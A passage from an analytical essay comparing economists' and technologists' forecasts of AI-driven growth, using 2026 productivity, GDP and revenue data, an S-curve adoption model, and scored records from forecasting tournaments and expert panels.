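Even so, $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, or roughly 0.2 percent of US GDP if every customer were American. If Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in each of the next two years, it would reach about a third of current US GDP, so either growth will slow a great deal by then or the economy will look very different. Growth has already begun to slow, from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third.

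### US growth in the third quarter of 2026

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). That is at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the past two years. If AI were already adding several percentage points to annual growth, productivity would almost certainly be growing faster.

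But we can't use the figure to choose between the economists' own forecasts, because nobody knows what productivity growth would have been without AI, and an effect of 0.2 or 0.6 points is smaller than the ordinary ups and downs. Some of the gain may not show up yet because of the J-curve. But we shouldn't credit AI with all the recent improvement either. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, find that the pickup in US productivity growth mostly began before generative AI came into wide use.

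GDP growth looks more impressive. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, or about 1.1 percent over the three months, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). The government had revised its estimate upward because of consumer spending and business investment, which the AI build-out was fueling.

Spending on a data center counts toward GDP while companies are building it, whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive. The investment boom is therefore good evidence that companies expect AI to pay off, but not that it has.

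Imports also complicate the figure because they don't count toward US GDP. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, $6 billion of it on imported equipment, GDP rises by only $4 billion. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through early 2026, but that the contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter because imports offset much of it.

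### How much of the gap delay explains

A delay has very different effects on forecasts for 2030 and for 2050. Suppose AI will eventually double the economy's output, and 1 percent of that gain had arrived by the start of 2025. New technologies typically spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point and slowly again at the end. A common formula for the share of the gain that has arrived after $t$ years is

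$$a(t)=\frac{1}{1+99\,e^{-rt}}$$

Here $r$ sets the speed. The table shows how many percentage points AI would add to annual growth at three speeds, both if it eventually doubles output and if it eventually increases output tenfold.

| Half of the gain arrives by | Doubling, 2025–2029 | Doubling, 2045–2049 | Tenfold, 2025–2029 | Tenfold, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
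| 2045 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 12.7 |
| 2065 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

If AI doubles output, it adds between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points to annual growth in the late 2020s at all three speeds, within the range of most economists' forecasts. Someone can therefore expect AI to make the country twice as rich and still forecast little extra growth by 2030. Delay explains the low forecasts for this decade well, including those from AI experts.

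It explains the late 2040s less well. In the five-group survey, economists' median growth forecast for that period is 1.5 points higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. If AI doubles output, this formula gives 1.5 points when half the gain arrives by either about 2039 or about 2058. In the first case, AI would add nearly 6 points to annual growth at the peak in the late 2030s, so a boom would have come before the survey's second period began.

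The second case requires AI to spread almost as slowly as electricity, which took about 45 years from Edison's patent to reach half of US homes and factories. The same period counted from ChatGPT's launch would end in 2067. Even Cowen, who cites electricity as a warning, expects AI to spread faster than that. Economists who expect faster adoption but no earlier boom need another reason for their low forecasts, such as tasks that AI still won't be able to do. Their argument would then be about the size of the total gain rather than its timing.

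Delay can also make the eventual growth faster. A hospital that waits until 2040 to adopt AI will install the AI available then. If models keep improving while laws and habits slow adoption, the unused gains will accumulate, and firms that finally adopt AI could catch up quickly. Past cases were mild, however. Productivity growth in Europe rose by only 1.3 percentage points a year during electrification.

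The current data count against technologists who expect a boom soon, but they don't rule one out. If AI eventually raised output tenfold and half the gain arrived by 2035, it would add about 30 percentage points to growth at its peak that year. It would already be adding about 2 points in 2026, nearly all of the 2.1 percent productivity growth that the United States recorded. That would leave almost nothing for every other source of growth, which is unlikely unless the J-curve is keeping measured growth well below actual growth. A path that starts a few years later would easily fit the same data.

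## Forecasting records and familiarity with AI

Technologists often say that economists forecast slow growth because they don't follow AI. Economists reply that technologists know the technology but misjudge how people will use it. Some forecasts are now old enough to test both claims.

The best evidence comes from numerical forecasts that people recorded in advance on a fixed list of questions, because nobody can later leave out the ones that turned out wrong. Predictions that people happen to remember are much weaker evidence.

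### Scored forecasts of AI progress

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose organizers also worked on the five-group survey. The organizers' review, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these were about AI's scores on difficult tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that occurred.

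| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying each group's four probabilities makes the actual results about 65 times as likely under the domain experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. This overstates the evidence because it treats the four results as unrelated. They all came from the same run of progress in language models, and anyone who failed to foresee it would miss all four. Counted as one result, they favor the domain experts by only about 3 to 1.

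The domain experts also expected fast progress in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual 0.01 million. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would forecast AI well and hydrogen badly, regardless of how much they knew about either. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate overall.

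The review gives no separate score for economists, so it can't show whether they did worse than AI specialists. It also found no link between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Accuracy in forecasting AI test results for 2025 may therefore reveal little about who is right about growth in the 2040s.

Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that the current trend would continue. Both sides can claim support from this, since economists extend the 2 percent growth trend and technologists extend the trend in AI's abilities. They disagree about whether progress in AI will eventually push growth above its 2 percent trend.

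### The expert panel's record so far

Economists made up 60 of the 277 experts who answered *Wave 2* (2025), a survey about AI in science by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's February 2026 growth forecasts resembled those of the five-group survey. The panel is young, and the comparisons below between its forecasts and outcomes cover all its experts, without separating out the economists.

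In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. It solved five of 15 problems, so luck may have helped.

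The panel's experts were also too cautious about software tasks in the spring of 2026. They forecast the longest task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, the research organization METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes.

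Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. Spread evenly over the period, 60 percent is about 6 percent a year. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026, little more than a year after the experts gave their forecasts.

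Economists probably shared these errors with the AI specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute found only small statistical differences between the forecasts of the panel's economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy experts, and groups that give similar forecasts can't differ much in accuracy. This inference rests on early averages, though, and is weaker evidence than scoring each group's accuracy would be.

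A direct comparison of the professions' forecasts may be possible in 2027. Respondents to the five-group survey also forecast US GDP growth and productivity growth for the year to the fourth quarter of 2026, and the revenue of the largest AI company at the end of that year. Scoring each profession's forecasts of all three would show whether economists are worse at forecasting AI and technologists are worse at forecasting the economy.

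### Technologists' forecasts of how people use AI

People familiar with AI have made forecasts about its use that have since been scored. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the predictions for 2025 that 421 people made in an online survey. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group resembles the technologists whom economists criticize.

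| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

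These forecasters predicted about half of the revenue that the companies earned. If technologists generally exaggerate how much people will use AI, the predictions should have been too high. The survey gave the forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure.

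They did overestimate public concern about AI, by a factor of three. Epoch AI sees this as partly a case of technologists overrating the importance of their own technology. But revenue is more relevant to the growth dispute than public concern is, and the revenue result counts against the economists' charge. That result covers only one measure over one year, however, and companies can buy a lot of AI before it makes them more productive.

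Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate over a short period as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, too, people with very different long-term views had similar short-term accuracy.

### The survey's 2030 scenarios and AI in 2026

In the five-group survey, economists and AI experts each gave the slow scenario about a 38 percent chance of best describing AI at the end of 2030. AI has already surpassed parts of that scenario, four years before that date.

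| Area | Slow scenario for the end of 2030 | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways | Passed in mathematics |
| Software | AI does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Probably reached |
| Factories | Robots do specific, repetitive tasks | Reached |
| Driving | No car can drive everywhere a person can | Still true |
| Housework | Robots load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Not clearly reached |

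AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. But mathematicians don't need laboratories, so this is weaker evidence about the moderate scenario, in which automated laboratories rapidly improve solar cells and fusion reactor parts.

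The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The scenario requires a 50 percent success rate on day-long freelance jobs, lower than the 80 percent used for METR's three-hour figure from May. But clients often describe jobs poorly, so a model that does well on clearly specified tests may do worse on freelance work.

Robots are much less advanced. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reported that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. The same month, Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

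Neither test shows how well a specialized robot would do in a real kitchen. The five-group survey also had a separate question about household robots, with a much higher standard. One robot on sale to the public would have to do at least four of five chores as well as a typical person, with more than 99 percent success. The chores were handling the dishwasher, doing laundry, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming.

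If giving the slow scenario such high odds was a mistake, both groups made it equally. The comparison therefore suggests that experts in general underestimate AI's progress at mental work, but it does not show that economists do so more than AI specialists. It also partly supports the economists' case, because physical tasks are among the most likely bottlenecks and robots have improved less than software.

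### Predictions that people remember

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised against training more radiologists because he expected AI to read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. He was much closer to right about how well software would read scans than about how it would affect radiologists' jobs.

With driverless cars, technologists misjudged both the technology and its adoption, since the last few percent of driving situations turned out to be very hard. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. Waymo's driverless cars carry passengers today, but regulators still restrict where they can drive.

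In 2025, Amodei suggested that AI could push US unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years, according to Karger and colleagues. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Economists in the five-group survey forecast 5 percent for 2030, or 6 percent under rapid AI progress. The November figure is closer to the economists' forecast, but most of the five years remain.

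Economists have misjudged technology too. Equitable Growth recounts that Paul Krugman announced in 1990 that the era of 2 percent growth was over. In 1998 he predicted that by about 2005 the internet would prove no more important to the economy than the fax machine. Productivity growth had already begun to rise by 1998. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the information technology boom added about 0.65 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the late 1990s. But productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s, so Krugman's pessimism about growth looks more accurate today than it did in 2000, even though he was wrong about the internet.

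The economists in the five-group survey now expect AI to add about half as much to TFP growth by 2030 as that boom did, and about as much by 2050. Economists' failure to forecast the boom shows that a long period of slow growth is a poor reason to rule out an acceleration, though it doesn't mean that they are missing a larger one now.

People pick these failed forecasts after the fact, usually because they are embarrassing. Hinton also spent decades working on neural networks while most of his field doubted them, and won a Nobel Prize for it, but critics of technologists rarely count that as a correct prediction. Nobody has a full list of what economists and technologists predicted about deployment over the past 30 years, so we can't tell from a few famous failures which group is wrong more often.

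### Whether economists follow AI

The claim that economists know too little about AI has not been tested. A good test would measure what they know, or teach a randomly chosen half of them about recent AI progress and check whether that half then forecasts faster growth than the other half.

The five-group survey included a quiz of five multiple-choice questions on current AI. They covered topics such as the length of software task that AI could complete at least half the time as of August 2025 (a few hours) and the share of software developers who used AI (a majority). Comparing economists' scores with their growth forecasts would be a first step in testing whether familiarity with AI is related to those forecasts. But five questions measure knowledge only roughly, and one of them, on sales of service robots, has little to do with the abilities that growth forecasts depend on.

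Economists who volunteer for AI surveys are also a poor sample for this purpose. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147, about 3 percent, completed the survey. Economists who work on AI made up 22 percent of the economists on the invitation lists but 35 percent of those in the final sample, while the share of well-known economists fell from 11 to 3 percent. The researchers' weighting corrected for experience and region but not for this difference in composition. Economists unfamiliar with AI were probably less likely than others to spend eight hours on the survey.

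A respondent to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey on the possibility of conscious AI, made a similar point. The respondent expected social scientists to be too skeptical, but also expected the less skeptical ones to be overrepresented among those who answered. The near-identical odds that economists and AI experts gave to rapid progress may therefore show only that economists who follow AI agree with AI experts.

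Better information might not raise economists' growth forecasts much, because in the survey their forecasts depended little on the odds they gave to rapid progress. To raise them much, greater familiarity with AI would have to change what economists think very capable AI could do for the economy. It might, since someone who has watched an AI system finish a week's work overnight may picture the rapid scenario differently from someone who has only read a description of it. Nobody has measured this effect.

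### Incentives and professional habits

Economists prefer simple models they can fit to observed data, according to Alma Mater's report on Tamay Besiroglu's talk at Stanford. They also tend to study what happens when an existing technology becomes cheaper and spreads, rather than when machines gain new abilities. Acemoglu's formula fits this description because it measures savings on a fixed set of tasks.

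This habit guards against bad extrapolation. Fisher and Severini recount that in the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal extraction to derive a "Law of Acceleration" and predicted that technological progress would become practically infinite by 2025. An economist would have been right to ask for evidence that the trend would last. But no data exist on an economy in which machines can do every task, so an economist who insists on fitted models is in effect assuming that such an economy will not arrive.

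Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, argues that the case for fast growth also starts from concrete numbers. A chip that costs about $50,000 can do roughly as many calculations a second as a human brain. If its software were as efficient as the brain, the chip could pay for itself within a year by doing a person's work, and the economy's productive capacity could double every year. The chip's price is easy to check, but the conclusion depends on software that does not yet exist.

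Concern for their reputations may make economists more cautious in public than in private. An economist who forecasts 2.5 percent growth and misses a boom would share that mistake with many colleagues, but would be alone in wrongly forecasting 20 percent.

AI companies have the opposite incentive. They need investors to pay for data centers years before the revenue arrives, and a forecast of enormous growth helps justify the cost. Warnings about AI can also benefit these companies. Fisher and Severini report that the investor Marc Andreessen has accused some chief executives of talking up AI's dangers to get regulation that would keep out competitors.

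People with a financial interest in AI may still believe their own forecasts. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress that outsiders often treat talk of human-level AI as a "marketing ploy" while engineers at the large technology companies pursue it as a serious goal. Someone who already expects AI to transform the economy is also more likely to join an AI company, so its staff might make high forecasts even if they had nothing to gain from them.

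The five-group survey removed some of these pressures but did little to reward accuracy on growth. Respondents earned an hourly rate, and prizes went to those who gave the best explanations. Moll and MacAskill, by contrast, will lose money if they are wrong.

### How quickly technologists' forecasts move

Incentives explain less of the forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that sells no AI but expects even faster progress than many companies do. It wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

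They made these changes even though they judged events were unfolding only about 65 percent as fast as in "AI 2027", according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Their next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates only slightly earlier.

The AI Futures Project made a much larger change in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

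Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives. But if the authors had already taken full account of the evidence they had, each revision would be about as likely to move the date later as earlier. All three moved it earlier, which could mean the authors have been too cautious. Three revisions in one year are too few to tell, particularly since all of them are based on the same trends.

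Other experts have changed their views much less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Assuming the panel agrees at some point this century that AI could outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, the median expert in spring 2026 expected it to do so by 2050.

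The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will gain certain abilities, and economists could accept its dates without raising their growth forecasts much. AI that replaces the best AI researchers in 2027 would still have to design robots that can wire a house or care for a patient, and companies would still have to build them.
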